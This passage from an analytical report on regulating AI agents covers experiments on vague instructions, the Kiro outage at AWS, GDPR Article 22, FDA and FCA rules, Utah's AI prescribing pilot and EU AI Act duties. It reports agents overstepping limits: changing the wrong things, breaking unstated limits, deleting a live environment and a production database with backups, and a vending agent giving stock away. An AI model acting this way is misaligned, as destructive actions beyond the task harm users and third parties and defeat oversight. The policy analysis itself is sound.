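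In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when agents act on vague instructions. They chose 69 routine tasks in running software systems, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release, and worded each in 32 ways, from exact to very vague. They switched off all requests for human confirmation and tested five combinations of model and harness. A program then compared the system before and after each run.

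The agents changed the wrong thing, or did more than the job required, in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination. Among runs in which the agent acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. Vagueness about what to change caused the most errors. When the instruction named the exact thing to change, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than necessary. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were.

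The stakes also made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and in 64.0% of runs where a mistake would spread to other people and could not be undone. A bookkeeper who moved £50,000 as readily as £50 would struggle to show that she had acted reasonably.

Huang and colleagues compared how AI agents perform when the goal is unclear and when the limits are unclear. They adapted 48 tasks, removed or blurred one kind of information at a time, and tested five models in four harnesses, in 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, agents finished the task within its limits 76.5% of the time. When the goal was ambiguous, they finished only 25.9% of tasks. When the limits were ambiguous, they finished 72.3%, but fewer than half of those runs stayed within the limits.

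When the researchers left the limits out, agents finished 77.5% of tasks and broke the limits every time. The violation rate looks worse than it is, because nobody had told the agents the rules they were scored against. The comparison is still useful to a regulator, because users will notice the unfinished work that a gap in the goal tends to produce, but a gap in the limits tends to result in finished work that looks like a success.

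The agents seldom asked about limits. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised their success rate by 24.1 percentage points where the goal was missing and by 3.2 points where the limits were missing.

The harness a model runs in also affects whether it asks the user a question. Ji and colleagues ran the same small OpenAI model in two harnesses. It asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, an open alternative. They suspect the difference comes from whether the harness gives the model a dedicated tool for asking. If so, the company that builds the harness helps decide whether the model asks the clerk a question or completes the payment without asking.

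### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage that the Financial Times put at 13 hours. The newspaper's sources, as summarised by GeekWire, said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. A senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

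Amazon published a rebuttal saying that the interruption affected a single service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also said that Kiro normally requests authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

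The newspaper and the company also disagree about how often this has happened. Amazon called the report of a second AWS incident entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in the company. In March, Fortune (2026) described internal documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted that reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon maintained that AI was involved in only one of the incidents and had not caused it.

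Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The misconfigured role explains why Kiro was able to, and the newspaper's sources describe why it did. Neither Amazon's statement nor GeekWire's report gives the engineers' instruction, so it is unclear how ambiguous it was. If the engineers had asked Kiro to fix a fault, rebuilding from scratch, which is a recognised fix, would have met that goal. The instruction would not have specified the method or the important limit, that the service had to keep running.

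Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but its claim about "any developer tool" goes too far. A fixed script with those permissions would have deleted the environment only if somebody had written a command to do so, and a colleague could have found that command before it ran. According to the newspaper, Kiro itself chose deletion as the way to carry out its task. The excessive permissions were a human error, but they did more harm because the tool could choose its own steps.

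Ji and colleagues describe a worse case from 2026 at the company PocketOS. An agent working on a test version reportedly deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on them. The user had meant the agent to work only on the test version, but nothing enforced that limit.

### Four possible duties and what they would cost

The simplest duty would be to ask when an instruction is unclear, but this is hard to write as a rule because almost every instruction is unclear in some respect. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models told only to ask either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Each question also takes time. If the clerk is at lunch, the invoices wait until she returns, and she may not know the answer because the warehouse manager is handling the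 timber.

Timing also complicates the duty. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information to agents at different points in a task. On one set of tasks, agents told the true goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 40% for agents never told it. By 70% of the way through, this information no longer helped. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, could wait until about halfway.

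When the models could choose when to ask for clarification, they did not ask at the right time. In 300 further sessions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, both around the middle of the task on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A sensible agent would check the goal with the user at once, but try to find missing facts itself before asking. A regulator would find it hard to write that judgment into a rule. It could more easily require providers to test their agents on complete and incomplete instructions, and to publish how often they ask needlessly and how often they fail to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues have shown that both rates can be measured.

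A less demanding duty would be for the agent to state how it has interpreted the instruction. Before paying anything, the invoice agent could write that it will pay approved bills past their due date, hold any that look disputed and change no bank details. This takes one sentence and doesn't stop the work. The clerk can object if she is at her desk, and an auditor can later compare the plan with the payments. Desai and Riedl likewise argue for giving users explanations in time to prevent a mistake as well as afterwards. But a statement made at the start can't cover a choice that arises halfway through, such as the timber merchant's offer. If the agent has to report every new choice, the record grows so long that few people read it.

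A duty to confirm before irreversible steps might have stopped both the Kiro deletion and the payment to the haulier's new account. Since the agents that Ji and colleagues tested barely reacted to the stakes, a provider shouldn't rely on the model to recognise a serious step. The harness needs a list of actions that always require confirmation, and somebody has to decide what goes on it. Sending an email is also irreversible, but an agent that confirms every email saves its user little work. Confirmation works best when it is rare, because frequent requests lead to the reflexive approval that Meta's executives described. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts.

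The last candidate is a duty to respect written limits, which the harness can enforce as it would the £2,000 payment cap. The drawback is that somebody has to foresee what to forbid, and the experiments on missing limits suggest that agents will not supply limits that were left out. The provider can supply the tools for setting limits, but the firm that uses the agent is better placed to choose the limits because it knows who handles disputes and who may change a supplier's details.

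Fixed limits are also blunt. A ban on changing bank details stops the fraudster, but if the haulier really has changed banks, it also stops the haulier from being paid until a person steps in. Code can enforce a limit such as "leave disputed bills alone" only if someone has marked the bill as disputed. Otherwise the agent has to infer the dispute from the timber merchant's email.

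## When a recommendation becomes a decision or an act

Three steps separate the email about the haulier's new bank account from the loss of £5,000. Recommending means proposing a course that someone else is free to reject. Deciding means choosing which course to follow. Carrying out the decision means changing something outside the program, such as a bank balance or a patient's prescription. In most offices a clerk proposes a payment, a manager approves it and the bank sends it. An AI agent can take all three steps in a few seconds, and its recommendation may be a line in a log that nobody opens.

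Many laws attach duties to only one step, whether the recommendation, the decision or the act, because each creates a different problem. People who rely on advice need a competent adviser. People whom a bank turns down need reasons and a way to appeal. Sending money or supplying drugs can be hard to reverse, so the law may allow only licensed people and firms to do it. These laws work if a court can tell the steps apart, which was easy when different people took them. But a firm that uses an AI agent can turn a recommendation into an act by switching off one approval setting.

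In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in consumer finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) describes this change in stages defined by what the human still does. At the "consultant" stage, AI compares options and makes recommendations, and the human decides. At the "approver" stage, AI prepares actions for the human to authorise. At the "observer" stage, AI acts continuously within agreed limits while the human monitors the results. Mills found that existing financial regulation works well up to the consultant stage but comes under pressure at the approver and observer stages.

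### SCHUFA and the credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

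A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. The company gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

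In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The significant effect came from the lenders' behaviour, since the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low.

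The court was mainly worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

This answer helped OQ, but it makes the legal status of an output depend on how closely customers follow it. Suppose SCHUFA sells the same score to two banks. One refuses nearly everybody below a threshold, while the other interviews low scorers and lends to 40% of them. Under the court's reasoning, the score is a decision at the first bank and probably only advice at the second, although SCHUFA did the same calculation for both. The judgment gives no percentage at which advice becomes a decision. A company selling an agent that ranks tenants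 or job applicants would therefore need to find out how often its customers depart from the ranking.

A decision under Article 22 brings a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a woman was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports, the court held that a company must explain the procedure it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. She should be able to learn which of her data the company used and how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over a formula, or a detailed account of every step, is not enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

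A company that uses a credit formula can check whether different data would have changed a decision by changing one input and recalculating. With an agent built on a language model, the company would have to rerun the case many times, because two runs with identical data may differ. It could then report, for example, that the agent refused the application in 18 of 20 runs with the missed payment on file and in 3 of 20 without it. The applicant would arguably learn more from this than from the agent's own written reasons.

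Article 22 leaves out much of what agents do. It protects individuals, so it would not help the timber merchant if the merchant is a limited company. A self-employed cleaner whose £1,200 bill the agent wrongly treated as a duplicate would have a better case if losing the money affected her significantly. The firm could reply that automation was necessary to perform its contract with her, but that is hard to argue if a clerk used to pay the same bills by hand. Article 22 also does not cover Amazon's Kiro deleting a system, because that was not a decision about a person.

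The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise between the member states then appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### California looks at the reviewer

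California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply by January 2027. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. A business using it must generally tell people beforehand, let them opt out in many cases and explain on request how it used the output.

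Technology "substantially replaces" a human if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. The regulator counts human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

A recruiter might understand a vendor's ranking of applicants, read every CV and be able to overrule the ranking, but still follow it 97 times in 100. California's rules probably don't cover the ranking, because a qualified person made each decision. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking may well be a decision itself, because the employer draws strongly on it. An earlier draft of California's rules was closer to the European position. It covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example as a key factor in it, but the regulator removed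 those words.

California's test is easier to plan for, since a business can train its reviewers and give them authority before it buys the software. It is also easier to satisfy on paper. The European test is harder to evade because it looks at what happens to applicants, but a good ranking and a lazy recruiter can produce the same 97%. The better use of that figure is as evidence. If reviewers almost never depart from the software, a regulator has reason to ask how long they spent on each file and what else they read. (Whether human review catches errors even when it is conscientious is a separate question, which belongs with human oversight.)

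### Medical advice that a doctor can check

US device law is concerned less with how often doctors follow advice than with whether they are able to check it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and riskier devices need the agency's clearance or approval before sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

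- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

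A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests antibiotics to a doctor, citing the guideline for each, can meet all four conditions. A program that finds a stroke on a brain scan fails the condition about images, even if it gives a clear explanation for its finding.

The FDA explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes medical sense, because a poor second option added for legal reasons helps nobody. But a list prompted the doctor to compare options, and with only one recommendation, more depends on her ability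 to check it.

The FDA expects the maker to describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how the maker validated it. The doctor also needs time to use that information, so software that warns of a crisis expected within minutes will usually fail the condition on independent review.

Language models make "the basis" of a recommendation ambiguous. If a conventional program calculates a dose from a published formula, a doctor can redo the calculation. A language model can cite a guideline and give reasons, and she can compare both with the patient's record, but the reasons are also generated text and may not describe what produced the recommendation. Many tools built on language models could qualify for the exemption if "basis" means the medical grounds for the advice, but few could if it means how the software reached that advice. The first reading suits the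 exemption's purpose better, since a doctor who can confirm that a drug is right for her patient doesn't need to rely on the software, though this works only if she does confirm it.

The exemption covers recommendations to professionals, but not a chatbot that tells patients what to take or an agent that places the order itself.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, rather than only recommending treatment. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), reports that the system may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and that human review loosens in stages.

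| Patients | What the physician does | Who decides before the patient gets the drug |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | The physician |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | The software |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | The software |

The same software can recommend a prescription for the 100th patient, then decide on and issue one itself for the 101st. A physician who disagrees with the issued prescription has to reverse it, and the patient may have already filled it. The pilot probably starts with acne cream because a few days' delay usually does little harm.

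If the physician finds no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures are valid only if the physician would notice an error and later patients resemble earlier ones. Reviewing a weekly sample mostly helps detect when the second condition no longer holds, for example because the company has changed its model or people with more complicated skin conditions have started using the service.

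Utah had already let another company's system renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. Renewing a drug is a smaller step than prescribing a new one, because a doctor has examined the patient and chosen the drug at some point, and the software decides only whether to continue it. Renewing can still be wrong if the patient's kidneys have got worse since. For a new prescription, the software chooses the drug, and after the first 100 patients nobody with a medical licence makes that choice first.

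A state can relax its own rules on who may prescribe, but it can't waive federal device law. Nolla's system was easier to treat as decision support while a physician approved each prescription. Once it issues prescriptions by itself, it no longer fits the exemption for software that advises professionals.

### When an agent makes its provider a financial firm

UK financial law regulates activities. A firm needs the FCA's authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, in relation to a specified product, by way of business. Mills explains that the technology makes no difference, and that the Treasury, not the FCA, sets the boundary of what needs authorisation, which lawyers call the perimeter.

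The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, applies this to firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents. It followed a joint statement on personal agents by the UK's digital regulators. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists the activities that may require authorisation: payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking and financial advice. Calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it from authorisation.

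According to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026), an agent crosses into regulated activity when it stops giving information and starts acting, by moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions. This is a good rule of thumb for payments but too lenient for investments because, as Mills notes, a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances is regulated advice. A product that explains what an index fund is gives information. If it looks at a user's age, debts and savings and tells her to buy a particular fund, its provider may need authorisation even though the product has not moved her money. If it then buys the fund, the provider may also be arranging an investment.

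A provider can therefore cross the perimeter with a software update. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes an application that starts by presenting financial information and later gains functions that bring it within regulation. The FCA expects some products to need authorisation at launch and others to need it later. It also concedes, as Albu reports, that the questions can be complex where a language model relies on personal context. An assistant that remembers a user's salary and mortgage may answer a general question with something close to a personal recommendation, even if nobody designed it to advise.

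UK payment law exempts technology providers that give technical support to payment services and never hold the money, but the exemption doesn't cover initiating payments from a customer's account at another institution. A software company that sells an invoice agent to do this may well need permission from the FCA. The firm with the overdue invoices probably doesn't, because it is paying its own bills, not selling a payment service.

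Regulated firms remain fully responsible for the agents they use, including those they buy from others, and their senior managers answer for them. Albu reports that the FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents at all.

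On 30 November the FCA followed this by setting out good and poor practice for firms, and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). The bank needs to know those limits too, because if it knew only that the customer had "authorised an agent", it could not tell whether the agent was allowed to pay a new account, such as the haulier's.

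Much of AI's influence on financial decisions falls outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the FCA as saying that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". Mills found that about 26% of UK consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, while few realise that the formal routes to compensation won't apply. Regulated firms complained that they aren't allowed to offer similarly personal help. They can now give "targeted support", recommendations designed for groups of similar customers, but an unregulated chatbot can tailor its answer to one person.

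Tightening the perimeter would protect the people who rely on these answers, but it might also take away the only help they are likely to get, since only about 9% of consumers use traditional advice. Mills recommended a review of general-purpose models outside the perimeter, to finish within three to six months of July 2026, before the perimeter changes. Reviewing first seems right for information and recommendations, but there is less reason to wait where an agent moves money, because existing rules on payments and arranging already apply.

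### A recommendation accepted by one click

When a person accepts an agent's recommendation with one click, it matters a lot who that person is. If a loan applicant clicks "continue" on her own refusal, no human at the bank has taken part in the decision. A click by a bank employee does involve someone at the bank, but it proves little about whether the employee considered the recommendation.

In their GDPR guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities say that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who clears 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she almost never changes one, the bank would struggle to show that the decision was hers. If the recommendation also came from an outside supplier, the SCHUFA judgment suggests that it would itself count as a decision.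 Under California's rules, the test would be whether she understood the output, analysed it with other information and could have overruled it. Neither law sets a minimum time, and 72 seconds might be ample for a file with one unpaid judgment.

For the FDA's exemption, what the doctor could see before clicking matters more than the number of clicks. A single click can express a proper clinical judgment if the software showed her the guideline and the patient data it had used. If it showed only "prescribe drug X", requiring more clicks would not make the advice reviewable.

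A customer who clicks to buy a fund makes the decision herself, but the provider may still have given regulated advice before the click and arranged the purchase after it. The click matters more for payments. Mills points out that existing payment frameworks assume human approval, and one click on a screen that shows the payee and the amount provides that approval.

### A recommendation accepted unless someone refuses

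Suppose the agent tells the bank employee at 9 a.m. that it will refuse the application at noon unless she objects. She might do nothing because she has read the file and agrees, or because she is on holiday. The log would look the same in both cases, so the bank could not use her silence to show that a human decided.

A recommendation that takes effect unless someone objects is best treated as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The GDPR requires safeguards similar to the chance to object once a decision is automated, so it would be odd if that chance also put the decision outside the law's scope. This also matches the European Commission's reading of "decision" in the AI Act. In California, silence is not evidence that anyone reviewed or analysed anything. A hospital agent that orders a drug if nobody objects within 30 minutes is also doing more than recommending, and the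 FDA's exemption should not cover it.

A bank could easily fix the problem by requiring the employee to record that she has read the file. That would bring back some of the work the automatic deadline was meant to save, but only for decisions important enough that the law requires a human.

Consumers raise a harder problem, because they often buy an agent so that they don't have to respond. According to Business Quarter, the FCA's advice to consumers mentions two ways to authorise an agent: approving each transaction, or letting the agent operate within limits set in advance. Both require the customer to do something. If an agent instead tells a customer that it will move £2,000 into a fund tomorrow unless she objects, and she doesn't reply, the only sign that she agreed is her silence, and she may not have seen the message.

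Limits set in advance are better evidence of what the customer wanted, but they leave more undecided than an approval does. Mills expects approval of single payments to give way to mandates, which are limited permissions that the customer can revoke, and warns that one-off consent may not be enough for an agent that keeps acting. Under a mandate, the agent decides on each act within the class the customer has authorised. A mandate to spend up to £60 a week at one supermarket leaves the agent little to decide, while one to "manage my savings" leaves it nearly everything, though the customer can give either with one click.

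## Product rules that assume a stated purpose and a stable product

EU product-safety law works well for products with a stated purpose and stable behaviour, such as a kettle. The manufacturer states what the kettle is for, tests it for that use, and sells thousands more that behave the same way. If the manufacturer later changes the heating element, it tests the kettle again. The AI Act applies this approach to software. Nannini and colleagues describe the Act as one module in a framework of more than 70 EU laws on products such as toys, medical devices and pressure vessels. An AI agent fits this framework less well because its user can give it a new task at any time and its behaviour can change without a new release.

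### What makes a system high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are one level below these on the Act's four-level scale of risk and carry the strictest duties short of a ban.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product, or the safety component of a product, that other EU law already requires an outside body to check, as with many medical devices. The second is to have an intended use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. The Commission includes software that sorts CVs for recruiters among its examples.

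Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Any other use is at most "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the provider of a high-risk system must consider in its risk management.

Having a person approve the output doesn't lower a system's risk class. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status. Annex III systems are exempt from that status if they do not materially influence a decision, for example because they only classify documents. But another firm, ADVANT Nctm, notes that the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which an agent does when it ranks job applicants on their personal data.

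The provider of such a ranking agent would have these main duties:

| Article | Duty | For an agent that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Find out how it might rank people unfairly, and reduce that risk |
| 10 | Control the quality of data | Check the data for bias, for example against older applicants |
| 12 | Build in logging | Record what it read and did for each ranking |
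| 13 | Explain the system to deployers | Tell employers what it does badly |
| 14 | Allow human oversight | Let a recruiter interrupt or overrule it |
| 15 | Achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declare how accurate it is, and protect it from manipulation |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | Keep written procedures for design, testing and changes |
| 43 | Complete a conformity assessment | Demonstrate all this before putting the agent on the market |
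| 72 | Monitor the system after sale | Collect evidence of how it performs for employers |

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives 27 July as the date the regulation entered into force, six days before the first deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

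Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

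Article 111 also exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, until their design changes significantly. That rule suits software that stays the same for years. But a provider may rewrite an agent's prompt and replace its model several times a year, and would have to decide each time whether the change was significant enough to end the exemption.

### One agent in two risk classes

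Suppose the firm with the overdue invoices also buys a general office agent. On Monday the office manager asks it to summarise the minutes of a meeting. On Tuesday she asks it to read 60 applications for a warehouse job and pick the best five. The agent has not changed, and on both days it opens files and writes text. But according to Nannini and colleagues, summarising meeting notes carries only transparency duties, while screening CVs carries the full set of high-risk requirements.

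With conventional software, the firm would probably have bought a separate recruitment program, and its maker would have known it was for hiring. The maker of the office agent may not know that any customer uses it for hiring. If the maker's sales materials cover recruitment, the agent was high-risk from the start, even for customers who only summarise minutes. If the maker clearly ruled recruitment out, the firm has changed the agent's purpose and may become the provider under Article 25.

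The manager might not have asked for a ranking. "Help me get through these applications" could mean summarising them in the order they arrived or putting the strongest first. If the agent ranks them, it moves the task into an Annex III area, although the provider didn't intend that use and the manager didn't clearly request it. The Act's definition of intended purpose doesn't deal with this case. The most sensible reading is that the provider of an office agent should foresee it and either prevent ranking or prepare for it.

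### The draft guidelines of May 2026

Before May 2026, it was unsettled whether a provider could avoid high-risk status simply by saying its agent was meant for other uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject this approach for general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable.

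A provider cannot exclude a high-risk use through its terms of service alone if its examples or advertising promote that use. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. If the terms forbid recruitment but the website shows a manager shortlisting candidates, the system would be high-risk. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that the standard may be hard to meet, since many providers mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

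The Commission also closes a loophole that would particularly suit agents. A provider might use one agent to extract candidates' qualifications, another to score them and a third to draft the shortlist, then argue that each does only preparatory work. According to Freshfields, the draft requires providers to assess the whole system if its parts share a purpose or jointly influence a decision, and this includes agentic systems.

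The guidelines remain a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation on them to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. No final version had appeared by early December. Even the final version will not bind courts, though national authorities will probably use it as a starting point.

The Commission is right about disclaimers, but its test still depends on what the provider writes. A provider can exclude recruitment in every document and still sell the agent to firms that use it for recruitment. Blocking that use technically is harder. The provider can refuse to connect the agent to recruitment databases, but a user can still paste in a CV, and training the model to decline such requests makes refusal likely, not certain.

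If a provider doesn't state a purpose, its assistant could count as high-risk in all eight areas. Few small companies could test one product for exam marking, border control and credit scoring. Nannini and colleagues advise makers of general agent platforms either to restrict the purpose by contract and by technical means, or to design for the most demanding use they can foresee. Most will presumably choose restriction. The duties then fall on any customer that ignores the restriction, even though that customer often can't test the underlying model.

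### Accuracy without a known right answer

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy measures in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems.

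These requirements make sense for a program that recognises tumours in scans. A tester can run it on 1,000 scans for which doctors have established the diagnosis, count the correct answers and repeat the test a year later. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that many agent tasks have no such set of correct answers. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Two competent officials might choose different families without either making an error.

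The consistency requirement doesn't solve this problem. The Act doesn't define consistency, and testers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so a poor accuracy measure produces a poor consistency measure too.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the best fit for agents, because it concerns how stable their behaviour remains as conditions change. But they find that the Act treats robustness narrowly, mainly as protection against technical faults through backups and fail-safes. They cite research finding that pricing software at German petrol stations had colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. A backup system would not have helped, because the harm came from how the programs interacted rather than from a breakdown.

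The objection to accuracy holds for a housing agent's final choice but applies less to the steps leading to it. A tester can check whether the agent read each family's income correctly, applied the legal conditions and stayed within the budget. Even when nobody knows the best outcome, the tester can count breaches of a written limit, as researchers did in some of the experiments on ambiguous instructions. A provider could declare those figures under Article 15, as long as it didn't present them as proof that the agent allocates housing well.

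Article 9 partly fills the gap by requiring the provider to manage risks continuously, including those that appear only in use. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the deployer's only duties relevant to performance are logging and monitoring, although the deployer often chooses the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings.

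### Anthropic's vending machines

Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave its model Claude a small office vending machine to run in 2025. Claude had to stock things employees wanted, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit. It noticed demand for speciality drinks and found suppliers, but it had lost money by the end of the month because it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

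Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. Results in its own offices improved substantially, though it is hard to tell which changes helped. The same system was then deployed at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues put the loss there at over $1,000, while the newspaper reported in its headline that it was hundreds of dollars.

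These models are now old, and Article 15 would not apply to a vending machine because it is not a high-risk system. The results are still relevant to what a test before sale can establish. An ordinary vending machine that delivers the chosen snack 999 times in 1,000 will do about as well in another building. Anthropic's agent performed well in one office and badly in another because different people were talking to it, so a conformity assessment based only on the first office would have been misleading about the second.

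Accuracy would also have been a poor measure of this work. The agent could have recorded every order correctly and delivered every item while giving the stock away. Profit is a better measure, but it depends on the customers as well as on the agent, and a provider can't sensibly promise it in the instructions.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the researchers could not have anticipated the creative ways in which customers derailed Claude. That is true of the particular tricks, but any shopkeeper expects customers to ask for discounts. A minimum price in the harness would have prevented both the below-cost cube sales and the free PlayStation, whatever story the customer told, and a list of permitted products would have prevented the fish purchase. Both are the kind of fail-safe that Article 15 mentions, so applying the Act's narrow idea of robustness would have prevented several of the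 losses, though it would not have helped the agent decide what to stock.

### When an assessed agent becomes a new one

Product law assumes that a product stays as its maker assessed it until somebody changes it. Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change made after a system goes on sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then needs a new assessment.

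The concept comes from older product rules. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, its handbook on those rules, treats updated software as a new product if the update changes the product's functions or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard has changed or grown, and someone supplies the modified product. Nannini and colleagues point out that this test suits a firmware update, which happens on a particular day, but not an agent that gradually accumulates memories. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

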